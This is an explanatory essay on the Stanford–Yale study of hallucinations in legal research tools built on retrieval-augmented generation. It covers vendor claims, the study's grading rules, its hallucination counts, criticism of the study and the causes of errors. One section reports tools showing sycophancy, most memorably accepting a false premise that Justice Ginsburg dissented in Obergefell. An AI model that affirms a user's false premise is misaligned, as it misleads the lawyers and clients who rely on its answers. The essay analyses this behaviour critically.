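# Varun Magesh and colleagues on why retrieval-augmented generation does not eliminate legal hallucinations

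## What did legal AI vendors promise, and what counts as a hallucination?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a database for documents relevant to a query, then gives them to a language model to write the answer from. In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, launched AI research assistants that use RAG. Their executives told lawyers that a trusted legal database kept hallucinations (the plausible falsehoods that language models tend to produce) out of the citations, or out of the answers altogether. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reported the first preregistered test of those claims, with the questions put on record before they were run. The six researchers, at Stanford and Yale, concluded that RAG reduces legal hallucinations but does not eliminate them. The three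 commercial tools they tested gave false or falsely supported answers to between 17% and 33% of 202 queries.

Whether that result contradicts the vendors depends on what exactly they promised, and on what one agrees to call a hallucination.

### Invented cases and closed-book chatbots

Lawyers had good reason to want a tool that would not make things up. In May 2023 a Manhattan lawyer became famous for filing a brief that ChatGPT had largely written. The judge complained of "bogus judicial decisions" and bogus quotes, according to *Hallucinating Law* (2024), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The lawyer faced sanctions, and Chief Justice John Roberts warned of hallucinations in that year's report on the federal judiciary. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is now listed in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by the Paris-based researcher Damien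 Charlotin. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

Court decisions only record the people who got caught, so measuring how often models hallucinate requires asking them many questions with known answers. Dahl, Magesh and two colleagues, all of whom later worked with Surani on the RAG study, did this first in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to four general-purpose models. Some queries were simple lookups, such as which court decided a case, who wrote the majority opinion, or whether the court affirmed or reversed. For harder questions,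 such as what a case stands for, the researchers asked the same model twice and counted a hallucination whenever the two answers contradicted each other, since at least one had to be wrong. This method gives only a lower bound, because it misses mistakes that a model repeats.

On the questions with recorded answers, ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2, the worst of the four models, 88%. The later RAG study gives the range as 58% to 82%. When asked for a case's central ruling, the models contradicted themselves at least 63% of the time. They also tended to accept false premises. For example, when asked what year the Supreme Court overturned a decision that it never overturned, they would supply a year.

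All four models answered from their training alone, without retrieving any documents, so the figures are weak evidence about a product connected to a law library. Dahl and colleagues listed RAG among the promising remedies, but cautioned that it depends heavily on the quality of the retrieval.

### Why retrieved text should help

The first step of RAG is retrieval. Software selects a handful of documents from a large collection, either by keyword or by comparing numerical representations of what the texts mean. The second step is generation. The language model writes a reply using those documents and the user's question.

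Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the year in which the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. A closed-book model has to answer from what it learned in training. For a more obscure case, it may have learned little or nothing, yet it can still produce a realistic-looking year. A RAG system looks up the case in a legal database and passes the record to the model, which then only has to report the date from the text instead of recalling it. Thomson Reuters stresses a second advantage in *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*. Training data stop at some date and the law keeps changing, so a model that reads current documents can report rulings issued after its training data end.

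A date is an easy case, but most legal questions are about what the law is. Three ideas explain why a real document may not answer such questions.

The *holding* of a case is what the court decided on the legal question, as distinct from the parties' arguments and the court's passing remarks. Judges often set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, so a sentence copied accurately from an opinion can be the opposite of what the court decided. An *authority* is a legal source, such as a case or statute, that a court must or may follow. Which authorities apply depends on place, date and rank of court. For example, a federal appeals court's ruling binds the federal trial courts in its own region but not those elsewhere. A later decision can *overrule* an earlier one, rejecting its rule so that it is no longer good law. In 2022 the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision overruled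 *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and with it the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. *Casey* is still a real case, and a search engine can still find many older opinions that apply it.

### What the vendors said

LexisNexis made the narrowest promise. When it launched its general research assistant, Lexis+ AI, in October 2023, it advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which covers only citations with links. The legal technology blog LawSites (2023) nevertheless reported the launch under a headline about hallucination-free *answers*, and a busy lawyer could easily have read the promise the same way.

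Serena Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, later wrote in a company post that "our promise is not perfection", that no generative AI tool can deliver complete accuracy, and that users should check any citation that comes without a link. In the same post, she also assured readers that the system "ensures the answer contains verifiable facts", a much broader promise than one about links. Magesh and colleagues include her claim of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" in their list of vendor claims but omit the sentence just before it, where she concedes that no tool is fully accurate. They quote the "not perfection" line in a separate note. A British edition of the post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, drops the words "hallucination-free" from both the title and the opening.

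Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 for $650 million, made the strongest promise. It said that its GPT-4-based assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", because its engineers had limited it to answering from known legal sources or not at all. Another Casetext marketing text said this design left "no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The study did not test CoCounsel, so its results are only indirect evidence about this claim.

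Thomson Reuters' claims fall somewhere in between. In the company's launch article, Erik Lindberg, a senior director for its Westlaw database, defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Lindberg added that built-in checks ensure that answers are "grounded in good law". Thomson Reuters also tells users in the article to read the cited documents before relying on an answer. In a February 2024 podcast interview, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Dahn seems to have thought the problem fairly easy. In a journalist's paraphrase, which Thomson Reuters republished in *Legal Industry Reaction to AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision*, Dahn called it "a pretty low bar to clear".

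### The study's definition

None of these companies had published evidence for its claims, and they did not agree on what "hallucination" meant, so Magesh and colleagues wrote their own definition. The earlier study had measured only whether an answer was true. Because RAG tools also cite sources, Magesh and colleagues checked whether the answer was true and then whether the sources supported it.

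The grader first decides whether the response is correct, incorrect or a refusal. A response is incorrect if it contains any factual inaccuracy, and an irrelevant response counts as a refusal. If the response is correct, the grader looks at the citations behind its key statements. The response is *grounded* if the citations are valid references to legal sources that apply to the question, *misgrounded* if a cited source does not support the statement or does not apply, and *ungrounded* if key statements have no citation. Responses that are correct and grounded count as accurate, those that are incorrect or misgrounded count as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded responses count as incomplete.

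Magesh and colleagues give hypothetical answers to the question of whether the U.S. Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) led to the warnings American police give suspects and has nothing to do with marriage.

| Answer | Correct? | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
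| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, citing nothing | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

The *Miranda* answer gets the law right, but Magesh and colleagues still count it as a hallucination because citing a source that does not support the answer is a false assertion. Without the citation, the same answer would lack something the lawyer needs, but it would not count as a hallucination because it would contain no false assertion.

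Under this rule, one false sentence in a long and otherwise sound answer makes the whole answer a hallucination. A partial answer counts as correct if everything in it is true.

"Grounded" also means something different here from its usual sense in computer science, where a response is grounded if it sticks to the documents the model received, even if they were the wrong ones. Suppose a lawyer asks about Ohio law, the search returns a Texas case, and the model summarises that case faithfully. A computer scientist could call the response grounded. Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded because they are grading the whole product the lawyer paid for, including the search engine. That seems right to me as a test of a research tool, but it means a "hallucination" in this study need not be caused by the language model.

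### Is the definition too wide?

Magesh and colleagues' main argument against the narrow meaning of "hallucination", which counts only invented sources, is that it leads to "a plainly irrational result". Under that meaning, a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be hallucination-free, because the case exists and the link works.

Jeff Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal division, told LawSites that the authors had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". "Linked", Pfeifer explained, means that the user can open the source and review it, and a missing link is a warning that the company could not match the citation to its own data. This is a coherent promise, and the *Brown* example does not show it to be false. What the example shows is that a tool could keep the promise and be useless. (There is some evidence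 that Lexis+ AI broke even the narrow promise: the authors mention a 2024 report of it citing cases decided in 2025.)

Dahn's "nearly zero" also looks different in context, because it was mostly about invented sources. In the passage, which LawSites reprinted after hosting the interview, the next sentence is about not often seeing "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". But Dahn had just complained that language models used on their own also make up "elements of a cause of action", the things a plaintiff has to prove, so the claim wasn't only about sources. A tool that gets those elements wrong misstates the law without inventing a source.

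The wide definition is therefore a fair test of a company's claim that its answers are "grounded in good law," because that claim implies that the cited law is good and supports the answer. It is a harsh test of LexisNexis's sentence about links, which is a much narrower claim if taken literally.

By August 2024 Thomson Reuters had more or less abandoned the narrow meaning of "hallucination". Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed replacing the word with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often use it for fabrication alone, while customers worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. Dahn also conceded that, even with RAG, it would be "quite some time" before answers were free of errors, which is close to what the study concluded.

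Finally, Dahn objected to counting all errors alike. He argued that a wrong reference under a correct answer does little harm because the researcher will notice it on reading the source. A wrong statement inside a mostly correct answer is usually easy to spot, in his view, as when five paragraphs state one rule and a sixth states another. He considered only entirely wrong answers a serious danger, since checking their sources does not always expose the error, and he described such answers as "quite rare in our testing" without giving a number. He added that lawyers have always had to check treatises and articles against the cases and statutes themselves, and that AI answers are no different.

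The complaint is reasonable, since a single hallucination rate does lump the *Miranda* footnote together with a flat misstatement of the law. But its ranking of harms depends on the assumption that the lawyer opens every source and reads it properly, which Magesh and colleagues dispute. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. When a real case does not support the claim, the lawyer has to click through, read the opinion, work out whether it is still binding, and compare it with what the tool said. Magesh and colleagues therefore think such errors are "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright". In Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), they add that a citation that looks authoritative can lead users to trust the answer more than they should.

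Magesh and colleagues did not measure how often lawyers miss either kind of error, so the "potentially" matters. There is at least one clear instance from the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, a lawyer admitted that a staff member had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to write the first draft of an appeal brief, which the lawyer then spent six hours supplementing. The authorities in the filed briefs were real, but some quotations were false, and the court found some of the legal arguments misleading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of RAG tools hallucinating, which is true only in the wide sense of the word. The judges held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, in a passage reproduced in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). They removed the lawyer from the appeal and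 refused payment for the work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

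## How often did the tools hallucinate, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4, then graded the responses by hand using their definition of hallucination. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 34 questions. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters assistant that searches only the company's in-house practice guides, also hallucinated on 34. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's general research tool, hallucinated on 66, and GPT-4 on 87.

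These counts are enough to refute the claim that retrieval eliminates hallucinations. They are much weaker evidence of how often a practising lawyer will encounter one, and most objections to the study are about using them to estimate that rate.

### The questions and the grading

Eighty of the questions were general research questions, such as practice questions for the bar exam or requests for an established rule ("What are the four fair use factors?"). The answers to 70 depended on place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or the law had recently changed. Another 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Twenty questions came word for word from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models, and another 20 came word for word from a bar exam course. The researchers wrote or adapted the other 162.

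Magesh and colleagues registered their list of questions on 22 March 2024, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools had failed. They departed from the plan in small ways, trying one question on a tool before registering and rewording 15 afterwards, mostly to make clear that a question about local court rules meant the federal court. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers each commercial tool's hallucination rate by one or two percentage points, and GPT-4's by four.

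The researchers pasted every question into the tools' chat windows by hand, starting a new conversation each time. They ran Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April, and Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May. They used GPT-4 closed-book and told it to cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". This instruction made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but it probably also led GPT-4 to answer some questions it would otherwise have declined, which would raise its hallucination count.

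One of three graders marked each response. They were instructed to fail a response for any false statement, "whether material to the response or not". On the ten questions that asked for a formal case citation, a response failed if the year was off by one.

To see whether someone else would apply the rules in the same way, a fourth grader marked 48 of the responses from the written instructions alone, without seeing the first marks. The two sets of marks agreed on 85.4% of them, or 41 of 48. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, because there are only three labels to choose from (accurate, incomplete and hallucinated). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

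kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The study's kappa was 0.77, which is good for judgments this intricate, but a second grader would still have labelled about one response in seven differently. Disagreement on that scale could shift a tool's hallucination rate by a few percentage points, but it could not plausibly reduce 66 hallucinations to zero.

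### The counts

The table gives the totals, with percentages calculated from the counts. The last column excludes incomplete responses, meaning refusals and uncited answers.

| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate | Hallucination rate, all 202 queries | Hallucination rate, answered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 | 37 | 131 (65%) | 17% | 21% (34 of 165) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 | 128 | 40 (20%) | 17% | 46% (34 of 74) |
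| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 | 51 | 85 (42%) | 33% | 44% (66 of 151) |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 17 | 98 (49%) | 43% | 47% (87 of 185) |

Published summaries differ slightly from these figures. Stanford HAI reported that Westlaw's tool hallucinated "more than 34% of the time", but 66 of 202 is 32.7%. The paper itself gives the tool's accuracy as 42% in one place and 41% in another.

The tools compare quite differently in the last column, which leaves out incomplete responses. Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI across all queries only because it gave so many incomplete responses. When Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool did answer, both hallucinated almost half the time, about as often as GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues found that answers from these two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, while Lexis+ AI did significantly better than both products.

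The rate across all queries is a fair measure of how often a tool does harm, because a refusal wastes a lawyer's time but misleads nobody. The last column is the better guide for a lawyer who already has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to contain an error.

With only 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and between six and seven for Westlaw's tool. The gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate and Westlaw's 33% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

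### Where retrieval did not beat GPT-4

On some kinds of question, GPT-4 with no documents to search did better than Westlaw's tool, which is connected to one of the world's largest law libraries. GPT-4 hallucinated on 1 of the 20 questions about established rules, and Westlaw's tool on 9. On 30 questions taken from Supreme Court cases decided between 2000 and 2019, GPT-4 hallucinated on 7 and Westlaw's tool on 14. Magesh and colleagues warn that these groups are too small for meaningful standard errors, and the Supreme Court result in particular could be partly luck. Retrieval also does not necessarily make answers to easy questions worse, since Lexis+ AI answered all 20 rule questions accurately.

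Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but the difference came entirely from two kinds of question: the 30 on plain facts and 20 on how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. On those 50 questions, Westlaw's tool hallucinated 10 times and GPT-4 33 times. On the other 152, Westlaw's tool hallucinated 56 times and GPT-4 54 times. Westlaw's lower total owes more to incomplete responses than to better answers, since 36 of its responses to the 50 questions were incomplete and only 4 were accurate, compared with 13 accurate responses from GPT-4.

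The study doesn't measure how much RAG itself helps, because it never runs the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to be built on GPT-4, but Thomson Reuters has published little about how it works, and LexisNexis has published little about Lexis+ AI. Any difference from plain GPT-4 could come from retrieval, the company's instructions to the model, checks on the finished answer, or a tendency to refuse questions. Jeff Pfeifer of LexisNexis made a related complaint to LawSites, that the study treats RAG systems as interchangeable even though his company also uses several other techniques.

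Testing the claim that RAG eliminates hallucinations does not require such a comparison, because the companies' products had retrieval built in and still hallucinated.

### The wrong Thomson Reuters product

The first version of the study, released on 23 May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and had no figures for Westlaw's tool. LexisNexis used the result to advertise that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses more than three times as often as its rival.

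Critics objected at once. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) complained that the researchers had used the wrong data for questions about case law. Greg Lambert, the chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, urged them to test "the ACTUAL LEGAL RESEARCH TOOL", as LawSites reported. Lambert had given Westlaw's tool one of the study's highlighted questions, about Justice Ginsburg, and it corrected the false premise that Ask Practical Law AI had accepted. That question was a trial run and is not among the study's 202. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes.

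This was a correct criticism of the comparison between the two companies, because Lexis+ AI could search cases and statutes, unlike Ask Practical Law AI. It is less convincing as a reason not to test Ask Practical Law AI at all, because Thomson Reuters marketed the underlying guides as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas".

Magesh and colleagues said they had asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool three times and been refused each time. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author, told LawSites that the refusals illustrated the lack of transparency they were writing about. Lambert replied in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* that Thomson Reuters had not released the tool to any academic institution, so Stanford had not been singled out. He also complained that the paper's first version mentioned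 the lack of access only on page 9, and suspected that the team had published early to put pressure on the company.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that only law firms could get Westlaw's tool at the time, and LexisNexis also noted that law schools had no access. We can only guess at the team's motive, but publishing did get them access. They began running their questions on the tool the day the first version of the paper came out, and released the revised version on 30 May.

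LawSites reported that the Westlaw product "did not fare well". Across all queries, it hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, the product the critics had wanted it to replace. But it also answered far more queries and gave more than twice as many accurate answers, 85 against 40. Its hallucination rate on the queries it answered was slightly lower.

Lambert called the revised research "rigorous and insightful" and agreed that the problems it described would outlast the versions tested. But Lambert told Steven Lerner, a columnist at Law360 (which LexisNexis owns), that the episode may have "put a stain" on academic research of this kind. That complaint is about conduct and gives no reason to doubt the revised counts.

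### Thomson Reuters's 90%

After the revision, Dahn, the Westlaw product head, replied in a Thomson Reuters post that the company's own tests showed an accuracy rate of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a third, more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* compared this rate with the study's 42% and called the two figures "radically far apart".

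The accuracy figures from Thomson Reuters and the study are not quite as far apart as they seem, because a quarter of the Westlaw responses in the study were incomplete, and so neither accurate nor false. A closer comparison is between the roughly 10% of responses that Thomson Reuters found inaccurate and the 33% that the study counted as hallucinated.

Thomson Reuters and the study also graded answers differently. The company looked at "the overall helpfulness of answers, and the potential harm of inaccuracies", it explained in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024). It added that errors often appear beside the right answer. A response with the right conclusion and one false sentence might therefore pass the company's test but would fail the study's.

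This difference could explain the whole gap between 33% and 10% only if about 46 of the 66 Westlaw hallucinations were slips that Thomson Reuters's graders would forgive. The published counts do not show whether they were, because they do not separate minor errors from serious ones, or false statements from bad citations. The paper prints ten examples of Westlaw's errors, and in four of them the tool made the serious error of stating the opposite of what the court had decided. But the authors chose these examples, so they may not be typical.

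The 90% figure is hard to use because Thomson Reuters did not publish the data behind it. The study has its own weaknesses, but anyone can read and dispute its grading rules and half of its questions. The company also conceded the main point in the same exchange with Artificial Lawyer, saying that language models "all hallucinate", even with RAG.

### Were the questions too hard?

Dahn said the gap arose because the study included "question types we very rarely or never see". Legaltech News took this to mean questions designed to trick the tools, in a passage reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*.

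The counts do not support that explanation. Only 22 questions had false premises, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated on just five of them. Excluding those 22 and the 30 questions on plain facts, which lawyers can look up without AI, raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37% (56 of 150) and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 19%. Among the kinds of question with at least ten examples, the best accuracy Westlaw's tool achieved was 70%, well below 90%.

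A better objection is that the ordinary questions were harder than lawyers' everyday research. Magesh and colleagues agree that they made the test challenging. They chose areas where courts disagree or the law is changing because lawyers need research most there, and because the companies made no exception for hard questions in their claims. A typical customer may well ask easier questions. But Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions about established rules, which are about as easy as legal research gets.

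Magesh and colleagues mainly reply that they designed the test to find out whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, as the companies claimed. Their figure is "not meant to be an unbiased estimate" of the hallucination rate in everyday use. Only the companies know what lawyers ask, and the mix of questions changes as lawyers learn what the tools can do and hear what the companies advertise.

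This is a good reply, but it limits how the numbers can be used. The 17% and 33% are hallucination rates on the benchmark's questions, not the odds that a lawyer's next query will produce a hallucination. Stanford HAI specified "benchmarking queries" in its headline, while Law360 wrote only "queries". The paper contributes to such misreadings by also describing its questions as representing "real-life legal research scenarios".

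The ranking of the tools is more reliable than their hallucination rates because every tool received the same questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated less often than Westlaw's tool in all four groups of questions, so changing each group's share of the questions would not reverse their order.

### Long answers, strict grading and a newer Lexis

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more statements that could be false, and one false statement is enough to fail it, as Lambert pointed out in 3 Geeks and a Law Blog.

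Answer length can explain only part of the difference between the hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool. If errors were equally likely in every word, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to match Westlaw's would raise their hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%, well below Westlaw's 44%. Ask Practical Law AI gave the shortest answers of the three tools and had a rate of 46%. The strict rule on citation format explains even less of the difference, because Westlaw's tool hallucinated on only four of the ten questions the rule applied to.

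Strict grading makes the headline rate a poor guide to how much of a typical answer is wrong, but a better guide to how often a lawyer who trusts every sentence will end up believing something false. Magesh and colleagues add that long answers also take longer to check, which is a drawback for the user even when the conclusion is right.

LexisNexis's chief objection was that the test was already out of date. Pfeifer told LawSites that a new version of Lexis+ AI, released in late April, addressed many of the problems, and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover the new version, and they had noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing while they were testing it. The objection has become stronger with time, and in April 2026 LLRX advised reading the study with caution because newer products had appeared.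 But only another test can show how much the upgrades have helped.

Repeating this study would be somewhat difficult. A company can correct the errors that researchers report without fixing their cause, and a model may have been trained on published test questions. Magesh and colleagues therefore kept a random half of their dataset private for future tests. But they could test the tools only by typing the questions into the companies' systems, so the companies had already received the private half too.

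## Why do the tools get the law wrong when they have the documents?

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had access, in principle, to every document they needed to answer the study's 202 questions, but they hallucinated on 34 and 66 of them, respectively. According to Magesh and colleagues, this happened because the tools often retrieved documents that did not apply to the question and often misstated the ones that did.

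### Why law is hard to search

Standard tests of question-answering software tend to use questions with one clear answer in one document. Many legal questions can't be answered from a single document. Judges build up case law one opinion at a time, so the answer may be spread across decisions from several courts and decades. If the question is new or unsettled, nothing in the database answers it.

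The tools can also retrieve sources that don't apply. Most search software ranks documents by how closely their text resembles the query, but a close match may come from the wrong state, predate a change in the law, or apply only under special conditions. Even when the retrieved document states an exception to a general rule, the model may repeat the general rule, because its training may have included far more text about the rule than about the exception.

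After finding the right documents, a tool still has to use them correctly. This is hard because judges write for lawyers who already know the background, and a useful answer has to combine facts, rules and holdings from several opinions without mixing up which court decided what.

Mistakes in searching and writing can compound each other. For example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision by a federal trial court in Virginia. The case is real, so the citation is "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense, but it has nothing to do with the question. The researchers suspect that the search software retrieved the case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in an opinion of about 900 words.

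The model could still have avoided a false answer by responding that it had found nothing about a Judge Wilgarten. Instead, it attributed the opinion to Wilgarten, then mentioned a Judge Ellis in a way that suggested Ellis had written it. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and Ellis had only made an earlier decision in the dispute. The opinion also wasn't notable, since it has only one citation outside the case's own history.

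### Four causes

Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by contributing cause. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations that involved each cause. One hallucination can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
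| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI, so its percentages are shares of a larger total and don't show that its search engine was much better. Poor retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 13 by Westlaw's tool, inapplicable authority to about 13 and 15, and reasoning errors to about 10 and 40. If the paper's labels are right, nearly all of the gap between the two products came from how the model used the documents.

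### Searching for the wrong thing

Some searches failed because two legal terms look alike. The "moral wrong doctrine" concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts when they did something morally wrong. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the doctrine, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

Other searches failed because the tool needed to do some legal analysis before searching. One bar exam question described a fatal plane crash and asked whether the court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss, which is a request to throw out the lawsuit. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in areas such as bankruptcy and patent litigation. The motion was only the setting for a question about negligence. A lawyer would recognize that and look up negligence, but the tool seems to have searched for the question's wording.

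### Real citations to dead law

An authority is inapplicable if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or is no longer good law. Designers of general-purpose software rarely have to deal with this problem, because they can often assume that every document in the collection is true and applies. Designers of legal tools can't assume this, because a law library contains many documents that were correct when written but may no longer be good law.

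In one answer, Lexis+ AI gave the overruled "undue burden" test from *Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, and relied on that case's description of *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

That answer came from a trial run that the study did not count, but Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in an answer that was counted. It cited three of Thomson Reuters's practice guides for the undue burden test. All three discuss the reversal of *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

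In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. For example, it correctly described a doctrine about when a court can decide several kinds of claim together, then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point.

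Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. The researchers never saw the tool cite a flagged case, but its answers did include claims with no citation. They suspect that the software writes the answer first, adds citations afterwards, and leaves out any flagged case while keeping the claim that came from it. If so, leaving out the case removes the lawyer's best clue that something is wrong.

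### Misreading the right document

Reasoning errors are the hardest to reconcile with the promise of RAG, because the model often had relevant text and still got the law wrong. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that when a bank takes back the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this does not count as returning "any part" of the property the bank lost. Westlaw's tool reported that it does, and cited *Robers* as the case that established this.

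Westlaw's tool also confused a party to a case with the court. In a lawsuit over the online game *Second Life*, the court recounted that the defendant, the game's maker, had announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property in what they created. The tool reported that the court had recognised those rights, even though the sentence it was summarising was about the defendant's announcement.

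Sometimes the tools make basic mistakes about how courts relate to one another. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska decision did not mention the U.S. Supreme Court case.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is mistaken, does not seem to have been a major cause of the errors, although one of the study's most memorable examples involves it. Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She had joined the majority, but according to Stanford HAI, the tool accepted the premise and said she dissented because of her views on international copyright.

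But that was another trial run, and the counted results were fairly encouraging. On the 22 false-premise queries, Lexis+ AI hallucinated 4 times, Westlaw's tool 5 times and closed-book GPT-4 twice. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated once, but mainly because it gave incomplete responses to 20 of the 22. Accuracy was higher on these queries than on any other group. In one query, the researchers asked for a decision showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, and Lexis+ AI correctly answered that only intentional action can.

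These were the only questions on which a tool got full credit for reporting that it could find nothing on the topic, which made the scoring slightly more lenient. The full credit was reasonable because there was often nothing to find.

Sycophancy does not explain every wrong answer to a false-premise question. Magesh and colleagues attributed none of Westlaw's hallucinations to it, including the five on these questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on four of them, and two of those answers were about Judge Wilgarten, where a bad search was at least partly the cause.

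### How certain are these causes?

Magesh and colleagues could not look inside the products, but each tool listed the documents it had retrieved. They compared that list with the answer and inferred what had probably gone wrong. They could attribute the error to the search if the documents were about the wrong subject, or to the model if the right document was there and the answer contradicted it.

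The tools did not show which passages the model had received, which often makes it hard to tell why an answer is wrong. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI discussed a case about deadlines in tax court. Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the excerpt the model received left out the information that would have shown the case to be irrelevant, or whether the model had that information and failed to use it.

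Many errors also have more than one cause. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues think the error came from a retrieved 1996 court opinion that was itself probably out of date. One could blame the search for returning an old case, or the model for turning a judge's remark into a rule.

The percentages are best read as informed estimates. The researchers report how often two graders agreed that an answer was a hallucination, but not how often the graders agreed on the cause. They also acknowledge that they did not consistently record the lists of retrieved documents for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. The large difference in reasoning errors between Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI would probably remain even if some errors were mislabelled, but I would not rely much on the difference between 38% and 34%.

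### What might fix them

Magesh and colleagues suggest several technical improvements. Software could expand a query with related terms before searching, which might have connected the airline's motion to negligence. Databases could record more clearly what each case held and how it relates to earlier cases, which might keep *Casey* out of an answer about current law. Developers could also train the search engine and the language model together, or adapt them to legal work. The authors warn that none would fully solve the problem.

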